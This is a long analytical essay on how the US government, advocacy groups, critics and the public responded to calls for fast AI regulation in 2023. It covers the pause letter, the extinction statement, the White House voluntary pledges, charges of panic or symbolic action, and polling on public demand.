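Many signatories had remedies in mind. A week before the extinction statement, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had proposed cooperation among the leading developers and an international agency like the one that monitors nuclear energy. Altman also favoured government licences for the most advanced models. A week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety backed proposals from researchers in AI ethics to make developers legally liable for harm and to ensure that people could override automated decisions.

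The Future of Life Institute published *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) on the day the statement appeared. The institute strongly supported the statement but also called for measures it did not include, namely a pause, treaties modelled on those for nuclear and biological weapons, licences that put the burden of proof on developers, and strict limits on publishing the most powerful models. It complained that two months of White House discussions and Senate hearings had brought no sign of a slowdown.

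### Why a priority was easier to answer than a demand

Anyone could check whether companies had stopped training more powerful models, as the pause letter asked, and a six-month pause starting on the letter's date would have lasted until late September. A government that offered less than a pause had visibly turned the request down. The extinction statement asked governments to make the risk a priority, and there was no similar way to check whether they had, because a research programme, a summit, a treaty or a set of pledges could each count as an answer.

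It also mattered who signed each document. Few people at the leading companies supported the pause letter, so a government could probably have granted its request only by confronting them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the extinction statement less than four weeks after meeting Harris. Having warned that their own technology might endanger humanity, they could hardly refuse to discuss testing it, but signing did not commit them to stop anything or to accept any particular law. Officials who wanted quick results could therefore ask for plenty that the companies could give without much resistance. The White House was already working on the pledges by then, so the statement can't have given officials the idea, but it made backing out awkward for these companies.

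The pledges also conflicted with the pause letter more fundamentally, because they required testing before a company released a model, while the letter called on companies to pause training new ones. As the Center for AI Safety pointed out in its newsletter that July, the pledges applied only to future models more capable than those already available, so they set conditions for releasing the same models that the Future of Life Institute had wanted companies not to build yet.

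Still, anyone who took the extinction statement's comparison to nuclear war seriously would have asked for more than pledges, because governments do not control nuclear weapons through promises from manufacturers. In the press release, Hendrycks called for as much effort against the dangers of AI as countries had made to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The statement itself did not oblige anyone to go that far, which made it easier for executives to sign and for officials to respond with modest measures.

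In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies called for the means to slow development, in an appeal that tried to combine broad support with a definite request. Fortune (2026) reported that companies feared losing ground if they slowed down alone, so the employees wanted government to help verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi thought the wording had widened the appeal's support, because people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. The employees asked for preparations for a slowdown instead of an immediate one, avoided the word "pause", and did not spell out the full danger.

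### What the organisers said later

In September 2023, as the six months ran out, the institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, said he had never expected an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, since many feared being called Luddites. By that measure, he thought the letter was an overwhelming success.

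Tegmark had an obvious reason to remember a different goal after the letter's main request failed. In March, the institute had described its "central hope" as a pause during which the competing companies would work out how to proceed more safely. But the institute could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, and the signatories who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec that spring had not expected one either. Tegmark's account is believable, though it makes the deadline look more like a way of getting attention than a timetable for governments.

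Tegmark still wanted to slow AI down, now through an "FDA for AI" modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Developers would have to wait until they had convinced experts that a system was safe and that its benefits outweighed the risks, so the length of the pause would depend on evidence instead of a fixed period. Albergotti objected that a dangerous system would already exist by the time anyone could test it. Tegmark answered that governments also regulate research on dangerous viruses, long before there is any product to sell.

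Two months after the pledges, Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, said that AI companies admitted a pause might be needed but would not say when or how it might happen. In the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), he argued that government needed the technical and legal ability to halt dangerous development, and said that the means to steer or stop it did not yet exist.

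Not all the signatories quoted alongside him shared his frustration. Bengio praised governments for their openness, and Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, was relieved to see officials working faster. But the psychologist Gary Marcus saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". He pointed out that there were no new laws and that no major company had committed to openness about its training data.

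Tegmark took a detailed list of requests to a Senate forum on 24 October, six days before Biden signed his executive order. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) asked for independent audits and licences before release, mandatory cybersecurity standards, a federal authority for general-purpose AI, liability for developers, and more money for safety research. He did not mention the July pledges. He warned that weak regulation could hurt the industry too, as it had at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. He wrote that the government authorised no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years afterwards. However, high costs had already reduced orders for American reactors before the accident.

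The Center for AI Safety was friendlier to the pledges than the institute was. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the center strongly supported them and hoped they would prepare the way for binding commitments. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #16* called them a starting point that could not replace legal obligations. Both organisations agreed that promises were not enough, but the center treated them as progress, while the institute kept stressing the powers that government still lacked.

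The Future of Life Institute took the same position three years later, when President Donald Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Aguirre welcomed the order as a step in the right direction but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". He wanted compulsory review before release, with the power to block a dangerous model. According to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, under one clause nothing in the order authorised compulsory licensing.

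## The critics who saw panic or show

The White House and the two nonprofits agreed that governments had to act on AI quickly. Some critics thought the hurry itself was the problem, a panic like many before it. Others wanted quick action too, but thought the loudest warnings concerned imaginary dangers and suited the companies that voiced them. A third complaint was that the July pledges were a show. People often treat these criticisms as one, although the first implies that governments should do less and the third that they should do more.

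### The case that Washington was panicking

Rob Atkinson is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank friendly to the technology industry. He had worked closely with Bruce Reed around the end of the 1990s. "We're in a tech panic cycle," Atkinson said in *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Politico's profile of Reed from the week of the October 2023 executive order. He thought the White House "should be the voice of reason and caution" instead of joining in. He was talking about the administration's general tone on AI and did not single out the pledges.

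The Center for Data Innovation, which has ties to Atkinson's foundation, had published a fuller version of the argument in May. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) described four stages in the fear of a new technology. In the first, few people know the tool and few fear it. In the second, campaigners raise the alarm, threatened industries join them, journalists compete for the most frightening story, and politicians repeat the fears in speeches and draft laws. In the third, people use the tool themselves and the alarm fades. In the fourth, the old fears look ridiculous and the campaigners move on to something newer. Grady and Castro put generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request, in the second stage and thought the worst of the panic was still to come. ITIF promoted their paper under the headline *Panic Over Generative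 AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023).

Their examples are good. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed cheap novels for murders and suicides, and one in Minnesota told of an 11-year-old sent to an asylum for repeating lines from a book. In the 1920s, after records had brought jazz into people's homes, headlines blamed it for murder and delinquency, and a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. In 1916 the British home secretary, Herbert Samuel, attributed much of a rise in youth crime to films, but in 1932, when he held the office again, he told Parliament that cinema did more to prevent crime than to cause it.

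Grady and Castro worried that politicians who legislate during a panic will write bad rules. Britain's film censors had two rules in 1913 and seven by 1926, and in the 1980s Parliament restricted home videos that now look tame. In early 2023, members of the European Parliament proposed treating text generators as high-risk, although the EU's AI bill had until then classified systems by their use. Grady and Castro wanted governments to "hit pause" on laws aimed at generative AI until the panic had passed, and then to legislate only against harms that had appeared.

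Grady and Castro accepted that some concerns were valid, such as those about deepfakes, computer security and intellectual property. But they chose their three main cases from the creative industries (books, recorded sound and film), and in all three the worst fears faded. Three cases chosen this way can't show how often alarm about a technology turns out to be false. Nor did the fears always fade without intervention. In the 1940s the American musicians' union banned its members from making recordings, and agreed to wind the ban down only after a Senate committee hearing and in return for royalties. Grady and Castro also accepted that age ratings for films have merit.

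A policymaker in the middle of such a cycle also has trouble telling justified alarm from panic, because the two grow in much the same way. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) uses a definition of "technopanic" that covers any intense public, political and academic response to a new technology, so a response can be a technopanic and still be right.

The events of 2023 also only partly fit the historical pattern. Monks feared the printing press and musicians feared the gramophone, but in 2023 some of the people building AI gave the warnings. Grady and Castro suspected Elon Musk of signing the pause letter to slow his competitors, since he set up his own AI company soon afterwards. That can't explain why Altman and Amodei, who ran leading AI companies, signed the extinction statement. Grady and Castro's confidence also rested partly on the belief that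 language models only parrot existing text, a belief that later models have made untenable.

The panic argument is even weaker as an objection to the pledges, because Grady and Castro asked governments to hold off on new laws and regulations, and the pledges were neither. Atkinson found something to praise even in the October order. In ITIF's *Biden Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Faces Enforcement Obstacles* (2023), he commended the White House for consulting across the agencies, but would have preferred something that Congress and the president had agreed on together.

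Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who is not related to the vice president, gave the opposite view in the same Politico profile. That spring, he and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that Reed had helped set up in 2018, visited Reed at the White House. They warned that generative AI would soon be able to exploit holes in computer code instantly and imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. Harris told Politico that the technology "affects everything everywhere all at once", and that government had to get ahead of it even before anyone knew exactly what it might do.

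Grady and Castro had already criticised Harris for claiming, in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared. In fact, newspapers had claimed that bicycles drove people insane. Grady and Castro also expected alarmists to say that this time was different. People have wrongly said this about other inventions, but that doesn't make it wrong about AI. Harris's warnings about code and voices are more useful than his general claim because anyone can check them, and AI systems can now do what he described in both cases, though not always instantly. His warnings also overlap with the risks that Grady and Castro took seriously. The two sides disagreed mostly about whether governments should wait for harm to occur before regulating.

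### Urgency about the wrong dangers

The pause letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The title is a nickname for language models, which the paper describes as stringing words together by probability without understanding them. On 31 March 2023 the four researchers objected to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They argued that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and companies deploying it, so regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

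Coldewey (2023) quoted the reply at length in the TechCrunch article *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*. The four blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, which gives great weight to humanity's distant future and, they said, "ignores the actual harms" of systems already in use. They listed the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, synthetic media that reinforces existing inequalities, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies document and disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold companies responsible for their products' output.

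These critics objected to talk of "powerful digital minds" partly because it obscured who was responsible. In a passage quoted in *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023), they argued that inflated language leads people to trust a program too much and to treat it as the one acting. People who think of a chatbot as a mind that might escape may forget that a company chose to build it, train it on other people's work and sell it.

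They still wanted prompt action, writing, "It is indeed time to act." They also agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Like Grady and Castro, they thought little of language models' abilities, but they reached the opposite conclusion about regulation because they thought a mediocre system could do plenty of damage if employers, police forces and landlords relied on it. Bender and Alex Hanna later made the same case against the extinction statement in Scientific American, citing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care.

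The claim that the warnings served those who voiced them needs separate evidence. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying that the pause letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. But the letter is unlikely to have been an advertisement for the leading AI companies, because it asked them to stop their most important work and few of their people signed it.

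The charge fits the executives better. After Altman testified to the Senate in May, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, remarked on the irony of hearing about harm from "people who are rapidly releasing into commercial use the system responsible", according to the institute's *The Senate Is Getting a Crash Course on How to Regulate AI*. A warning about future models can help a company by making its present product sound impressive, shifting attention to products nobody can yet buy, and making its own experts indispensable to any government that wants to respond.

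Brandie Nonnecke, who runs a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, said of the pledges that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded" (Tech Brew, *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*, 2023). Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR that big companies like such agreements because they are already established, while newcomers have no say.

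However, a warning can be true even if the company giving it stands to profit. Several of the most prominent signatories, including Bengio, were academics who weren't selling chatbots, and Hinton had left Google before he signed. The critics had a stronger case when they pointed to what the warnings left out.

The pledges partly support the critics. Most of the promises applied only to future models, so they did not cover the chatbots people were using in July 2023. Bender also objected that the companies had agreed to pay attention to whether models could copy themselves, which did not sound to her like "grounded thinking about actual risks". But the pledges also covered research on bias and privacy, and there was a practical reason for their narrow scope. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures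 Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that so many developers could build narrower systems that getting promises from all the relevant ones would be nearly impossible. He thought those systems needed regulation too.

Reed refused to choose between present and future harms. "My job is to lose sleep over both," he told Politico, and he worried as much about scammers as about home-made biological weapons. In VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, his former colleague Alondra Nelson said a group of policy experts she belonged to also thought that neglected present-day harms and uncertain future ones both warranted urgent attention. Both Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the statement in the headline, which was about AI's harms, so the two camps were closer than their quarrel over the pause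 letter suggested.

The pledges gave more weight to future models than to current harms, since it is harder to give both the same staff and time than to worry about both. The rest of the government's work was more balanced. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI in July, and Bender and Nonnecke thought the agency was an effective regulator. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, had spent the summer trying to keep the White House focused on biased algorithms. She was "thrilled" with the October order, which among other things called for an investigation of how AI screening could violate housing law. The criticism that the government focused on the wrong risks therefore applies more to the July pledges than to Biden's AI policy as a whole.

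### The charge that the pledges were a show

Bender thought the White House might have felt stymied by a divided Congress. Officials "want to look like they're doing something, but there's no teeth here," she told Tech Brew. Jake Denton of the conservative Heritage Foundation also called the agreement "toothless" and expected little to change, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech*. The Washington Times (2023) stated as fact that the administration wished "to be seen taking action" while officials considered regulations.

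Consumer Watchdog's *The White House AI Guidelines* (2023) makes the charge in more detail. Justin Kloczko, who wrote it for the California advocacy group, called the agreement closer to a public relations move than to meaningful action. The companies had promised testing, but many of them already did it, and the agreement did not specify who would run the tests or what they had to include. The companies had also promised to report on their models' risks, but they were not accountable to anyone in particular. Kloczko wanted an executive order requiring them to follow the guidance the government had already published.

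In a 1960 article, *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, the American political scientist Murray Edelman gave the classic explanation of how such a show can work. He developed it in his 1964 book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*. He asked why people who demand the regulation of an industry often go quiet once a government announces some, even if they get little from it. He argued that most of them can't follow how a rule works in practice, so they take a new law or agency as a sign that somebody has the threat under control and turn to other things. The industry is organised and follows the details closely, so it can keep winning concrete benefits with fewer people objecting.

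Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010) quotes Edelman's example of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters and was most emphatic about their duty to the public when it allowed more concentrated control of broadcasting in an area. Edelman wrote about quiescence instead of apathy because anyone can observe whether people have stopped making demands, whereas apathy is a state of mind. Applied to 2023, his theory would predict that the pledges reduced the demand for an AI law and that the companies gained a tangible benefit, such as freedom to keep releasing models without a licence. This could happen without any cynicism, since the public may relax too early even if officials believe in the pledges.

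Reassurance can be more than a trick, since it may do some good when the public overestimates a danger. *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (Langlois, 2009), a blog post named after Edelman's book, discusses the legal scholar Amitai Aviram, who studied people who benefit from closing the gap between a real risk and the public's perception of it. Anyone who thinks Washington panicked therefore has little reason to complain that the pledges were empty, since a token gesture would suit an exaggerated fear.

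A government that uses symbols may also be taking other action. In *Symbolic Policy*, Boussaguet and Faucher studied how European governments responded to Covid-19 in 2020 and how France responded to the terrorist attacks of 2015. They concluded that all politicians use symbols, knowingly or not, and that in an emergency symbols help leaders reassure people and claim legitimacy. The same governments also closed schools and declared states of emergency.

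Moshe Maor, an Israeli political scientist, has studied policies that are out of proportion to the problem they address. A government overreacts when its policy does society more harm than good, and underreacts when it responds too slowly or too weakly to a growing risk. Maor treats these as possible choices as well as mistakes, because a leader may overreact on purpose to look decisive, or underreact to avoid a damaging fight. In these terms, Atkinson feared an overreaction, while Bender saw an underreaction presented as action. Deciding between them would require knowing how large the danger was, and Prabhakar had admitted that nobody yet had the tools to tell whether a model was safe. But the pledges imposed little burden, so it is hard to call them an overreaction even if the danger was small.

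### How to recognise a symbolic act

If officials mainly want to be seen acting and companies want to give up as little as possible, the two sides will tend to agree on promises that match what the companies already do. They will announce these promises at a staged event, set no deadlines and make nobody responsible for enforcement. But officials who sincerely wanted results and had only weeks to get them might produce much the same thing.

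Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, told VOA that the companies already did many of the things they were agreeing to. This would be expected if the pledges were a show, but also if officials asked companies for ideas and gave them a month, because a company can quickly promise only what it already does or has planned. Writing down a good practice may also stop a company from dropping it when competition gets harder. A better test is whether the promises required anything new of at least some signatories. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a later study of 16 companies' public disclosures, gave them an average score of 52% overall and only 17% for protecting model weights, which suggests that the promises went beyond what many companies could show they were doing.

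The staged event is the weakest sign that the pledges were for show. Governments stage announcements of good laws as well as bad ones, and publicity matters more for voluntary pledges than for laws because the main penalty for breaking a pledge is embarrassment.

A missing deadline is harder to explain by haste, because officials can write a date into a document in a minute, without a statute. Some of the work depended on tools that didn't exist yet, so a date for finishing it would have been a guess, but the companies could still have promised to report their progress by a certain day. Sincere officials might have given up the dates to get seven signatures, so a missing deadline raises suspicion but doesn't prove that they were insincere.

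Haste is a much better excuse for the lack of fines than for the lack of checks on whether companies kept their promises. Even sincere officials had no legal authority to fine a company for breaking its promise, but they could have asked an agency or an outside group to collect and publish evidence. Fist applauded the pledges but wanted companies to have a way to prove that they had kept them. On security especially, he saw "a big difference between doing something on paper" and doing it well enough to reduce the risk.

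The most useful sign of whether officials were short of time or wanted a show is whether they later add the dates, checks and legal force that the pledges lacked. Officials who wanted a show have little reason to add them, because they already have what they wanted. Under Edelman's theory, the people who had demanded action should also have gone quiet by then.

### Was it a first step?

Paul Scharre, who directs studies at the Center for a New American Security, called the pledges "a valuable first step", but said they had to lead to binding regulations. Others agreed, including the White House in the text of the pledges. Jim Steyer, who complained of companies' "lip service", still commended the White House in Common Sense Media's *Statement on White House Commitment to Managing the Risks* (2023), which presents the pledges as a first step towards bipartisan legislation.

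The law firm DWT, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), expected binding rules to take time, and thought the pledges offered "some measure of accountability" until then and a possible framework for later rules. In *Collaborative AI Governance Arrives at the White House*, Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at Santa Clara University, argued that a promise might change behaviour even without an enforcer. She had found that many people in AI companies wanted to be more open about their work, but company guidelines and fear of liability held them back. A public promise from their employer to share information would give them an argument to use inside the company.

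Nonnecke was sceptical in Tech Brew, but six days later published *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023). Even there, Nonnecke conceded that it was easy to call the pledges too weak, too vague and too late. Scharre found a "gaping hole" in the promise that companies would release model weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks. A company could keep that promise and still publish a model whose safeguards anyone could strip out. Meta had released Llama 2 in the same week as the pledges, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

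It is also easy to call any weak measure a "first step", since the label can't be proved wrong until there has been time for a second. Scharre's use of it is more demanding because he said where the step had to lead. His colleague Michael Depp saw a flurry of activity on AI from the administration up to July 2023, mostly "nonbinding statements or voluntary frameworks". He thought the country would need Congress to act to get beyond those.

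## How much the public and Congress wanted fast action

Rob Atkinson thought the White House had joined a panic, and Emily Bender suspected that officials wanted to look busy. Each explanation makes most sense if people outside the administration were pressing it to act. Polls from 2023 are strong evidence that AI worried many Americans, but much weaker evidence that they wanted the government to take any particular action by that summer.

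Concern, salience and demand are distinct. People express concern when they tell a pollster that AI worries them. An issue is salient when they rank it high among the country's problems. Demand means that they want a particular act, such as a licensing law, and want it soon, and only demand pressures a government to act by a certain time. People can be concerned about an issue that isn't salient to them. Someone may agree that an asteroid could wipe out humanity and not think about asteroids again until the next poll. An issue can also be salient without creating demand, since a voter may rank inflation first but have no idea what Congress should do about it.

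### How many people were worried

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center found that 42% of American adults had heard nothing about the chatbot, 39% had heard a little and 18% a lot, according to PRsay's *Most Americans Know of ChatGPT, but Few Have Tried It, Surveys Find* (2023). Only 14% of the sample, which TechSpot put at 10,000 people, had ever used it. The well-known estimate of 100 million users was worldwide, so it was consistent with most Americans never having tried ChatGPT.

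Public concern about AI was spreading faster than its use. For *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, Pew Research Center surveyed 11,201 adults between 31 July and 6 August. Asked about the increased use of AI in daily life, 52% said they were more concerned than excited and 10% said they were more excited than concerned. Respondents could also say they felt both equally. The concerned share had been 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch.

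Pew's survey is probably the best evidence on concern. Pew had no cause to promote, and it recruits its panel from randomly drawn home addresses instead of relying on volunteers. Concern rose even among people who had heard a lot about AI, leading excitement by 31% to 23% in December and by 47% to 15% in August. Grady and Castro expected alarm to fade as people became familiar with a technology, but by August it had not. However, Pew's question did not mention the government, and someone annoyed by customer service chatbots could give the same answer as someone who feared extinction.

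Alarm was higher in a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 4,415 adults from 9 to 15 May, in which 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to the Reuters story *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), published in Daily Maverick. In the same poll, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Agreement was higher among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2020 (70%) than among Biden voters (60%). The interviews ended the day before Sam Altman testified to the Senate, so coverage of his testimony can't have produced the result.

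The word "could" makes this number hard to interpret, because someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can still agree. Reuters also described the same 61% as believing that AI "poses risks to humanity", a milder claim. Landon Klein, who directed US policy at the Future of Life Institute, said that public perception was "consistent with the need to take action". That was fair, but people could just as easily have given this answer with no particular action in mind. By contrast, the same story reported that 77% of Americans supported a specific policy on crime, increasing police funding.

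### What the wording changed

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about the pause letter, and 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, while 13% opposed it. In the question, YouGov first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", but did not mention that anybody disagreed.

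Later that month, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version of the question. It mentioned only "some" technology leaders, added that others disagreed, and included a neutral answer option. Support was 51% and opposition 25%. Support was 60% in one of YouGov's follow-up versions that briefly stated the opposing case. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version, but support varied by up to 18 points depending on who asked and how. Many respondents probably learned of the proposal from the question.

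Rethink Priorities then asked how much people worried, in their daily lives, about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. About 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. The think tank had included this question because it suspected that people who told pollsters they were "very concerned" might mean that they thought a disaster was likely, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they often worried about it. The answers suggest that few people often worried about AI, although half of respondents would have supported stopping the most advanced research for six months.

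The same researchers repeated the poll on 2 and 3 June, days after the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. Rethink Priorities reported that 59% of the 2,407 adults shown the statement agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Yet 68% still worried only a little or not at all. The researchers calculated that a randomly chosen person from June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen person from April, where 50% would mean no difference. The chief executives' meeting at the White House, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement all came between the two polls.

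People who agreed with the statement also did not necessarily think AI was as great a risk as nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities asked people in April to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. The researchers warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support the policies needed to carry it out.

Rethink Priorities paid for this work itself. It recruited people through Prolific, a paid survey website, and weighted the results to match the population. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), an overview of some 28 surveys, lists Rethink Priorities among the sponsors that may have an agenda. An organisation that wants more attention for the dangers of AI has little reason to understate how often people think about them, so its figures on daily worry are more believable than its figures on support.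 The headline of its September press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), mentioned only the support.

### The country's most important problem

For decades the pollster Gallup has asked Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It phones about a thousand adults each month and doesn't read them a list of answers, so they name AI only if they think of it themselves. The closest category to AI in the results is the advancement of computers and technology. In Gallup (2023), which covers April to October, that category stayed below 0.5% every month. About two of 1,013 people mentioned it in April, when the pause letter was recent news, and nobody did in October.

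Answers to the question do shift quickly when the public is alarmed. Gallup recorded a rise in the share of respondents naming guns from 1% in March 2023 to 7% in April, after a shooting at a Nashville school on 27 March. The pause letter became widely known in the same week but had no visible effect on the answers. The share naming immigration rose from 9% in August 2023 to 28% the following February, according to Gallup (2024), while the share naming technology did not reach 1% until March 2024.

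A low score on this question does not show that people were unconcerned, though. Only 2% named health care in April 2023, but when Gallup read people a list of problems the month before, 54% said they worried about health care "a great deal". The same comparison can't be made for AI, because Gallup did not include it in the list of 14 worries it read out in 2024. Someone who feared losing a job to a chatbot might also have answered "unemployment", which Gallup counts separately.

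A fairer test would remind people of AI and then have them compare it with other issues, as the polling company Morning Consult did for the news site Axios in autumn 2023. In that poll, 69% of adults were concerned about the development of AI, but only 27% called regulating it a top priority, and another 33% thought it important but less pressing. Regulating AI ranked 11th of 15 issues, behind health care, immigration, gun reform and the threat of a government shutdown, among others, according to the Benton Institute's *AI Regulation is Not a Priority for Americans*.

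Axios published these results in November, after the pledges and a week after Biden's executive order, so they can't establish how people would have ranked AI in May. But Gallup's monthly figures give no sign of an earlier peak. Public pressure over AI was far weaker than the pressure over immigration in early 2024.

### Polls that asked about action

The nearest thing to a measure of demand came from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter control of big technology companies. On 4 May, the day of the White House meeting, it announced that 54% of voters believed Congress should take "swift action" on AI. *By 2-to-1 margin, voters nationwide want Congress to regulate AI* (2023) gives the full statement, which described regulation that promotes privacy, fairness and safety and brings the greatest benefit with the smallest risk. The 54% figure is surprisingly low, since the statement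 mentioned no drawbacks to such regulation.

The poll's opening question was also loaded. Change Research, which conducted the poll, interviewed 1,208 registered voters online between 28 April and 2 May. One answer they could choose was that Congress should lead on AI policy "because it represents the public interest", while technology companies are motivated by profit. Even with that argument supplied, only 41% chose it, according to Tech Oversight Project's *Nationwide Survey* (2023). About a third were undecided. Republicans and Democrats answered almost identically, which was unusual in 2023 and meant that a politician of either party could take up the subject without much risk.

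The AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI, commissioned its first poll from YouGov in 2023. *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*, published in The Hill, reports that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development. According to AI Impacts, the alternative was to develop and deploy AI more quickly, which 12% chose. When the research company Public First also offered the option of continuing at about the same pace, 39% chose it and 33% wanted to slow down, less than half the share in the institute's poll.

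In the institute's poll, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, and 56% said they would support a federal agency to regulate AI, with 14% opposed. Voters could hold these views and still welcome pledges as a stopgap. But to the extent that they wanted anything specific, they wanted public authority over the companies, which White House officials could not establish in 78 days.

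Support for regulation also predated the urgency. In November 2022, a survey by the pollster Harris and the research organisation MITRE found that 82% of adults supported government regulation of AI. Elsey and Moss, who ran the Rethink Priorities polls, cite it for comparison in their April report, which found 70% in favour of an agency that would oversee AI as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. ChatGPT launched only at the end of that November, so hardly any of the Harris respondents can have used it. Broad support for regulation in 2023 is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot had made the public impatient.

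An October 2023 poll described in AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* tested support for several measures against AI-generated deception in elections. About 66% favoured a federal ban on false or misleading AI images in political advertisements, 65% wanted technology companies to label AI content, and 62% wanted politicians to pledge not to use it in their campaigns. The ban was only four points more popular than the pledge. People tend to approve of whatever remedy a pollster offers for something they dislike, so a government could have read these results as support for almost any measure it preferred.

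### Attention in Congress

Members of Congress sounded more impatient than their voters. On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, together with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, opened the hearing by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that imitated his voice. Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle and added, "Globally, this is exploding."

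Altman asked the senators to regulate his industry and suggested a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. Marcus also wanted an agency. Montgomery disagreed, preferring rules for risky uses of AI to rules for the technology itself. The senators were also divided over an agency, but not by party. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, liked the idea, while Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, expected the industry to capture the agency and preferred to let injured people sue. Nearly everyone in the room thought Congress should do something, but the senators had no bill before them that they could have passed that summer, and there was no agreement on what one should contain.

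In a speech in Washington on 21 June, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, responded to this mood by presenting a framework for AI legislation and talking of acting within months. The framework set out goals such as security and accountability, but it was not a bill. Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings would be too slow, so he planned a series of private forums for the autumn, where senators would question executives, researchers and critics together. Tegmark sent his list of requests to one of these forums. They ran until December, and in May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a road map that recommended more spending on research and left most of the law-making to the committees.

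The number of AI bills in Congress also rose steeply. The 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field, counted 181 in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world rose from 1,247 to 2,175 over the same period. These counts track attention well but are a poor measure of demand for fast action, because a member can introduce a bill in an afternoon without expecting a vote on it, and a long bill with one short clause on AI counts as much as a plan for a new regulator.

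A floor vote would be better evidence of urgency, since it takes up time that Congress could spend on something else. Congress passed no general AI law in 2023, which fits the idea that members felt little pressure from constituents. Axios' *Poll* (2023) suggested in November that the public's "lack of urgency" might let Congress delay until after the 2024 election. But a divided Congress also fails to pass bills that voters badly want, so its inaction doesn't show how much they wanted an AI law.

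### Acting before voters ask

The polls indicate that most Americans were uneasy about AI and would have accepted a good deal of regulation, but not that they were pressing for it within weeks or months. When Zients said that the government had to measure time in weeks, he was describing his own view of the technology, and there is little sign that voters had asked for that speed.

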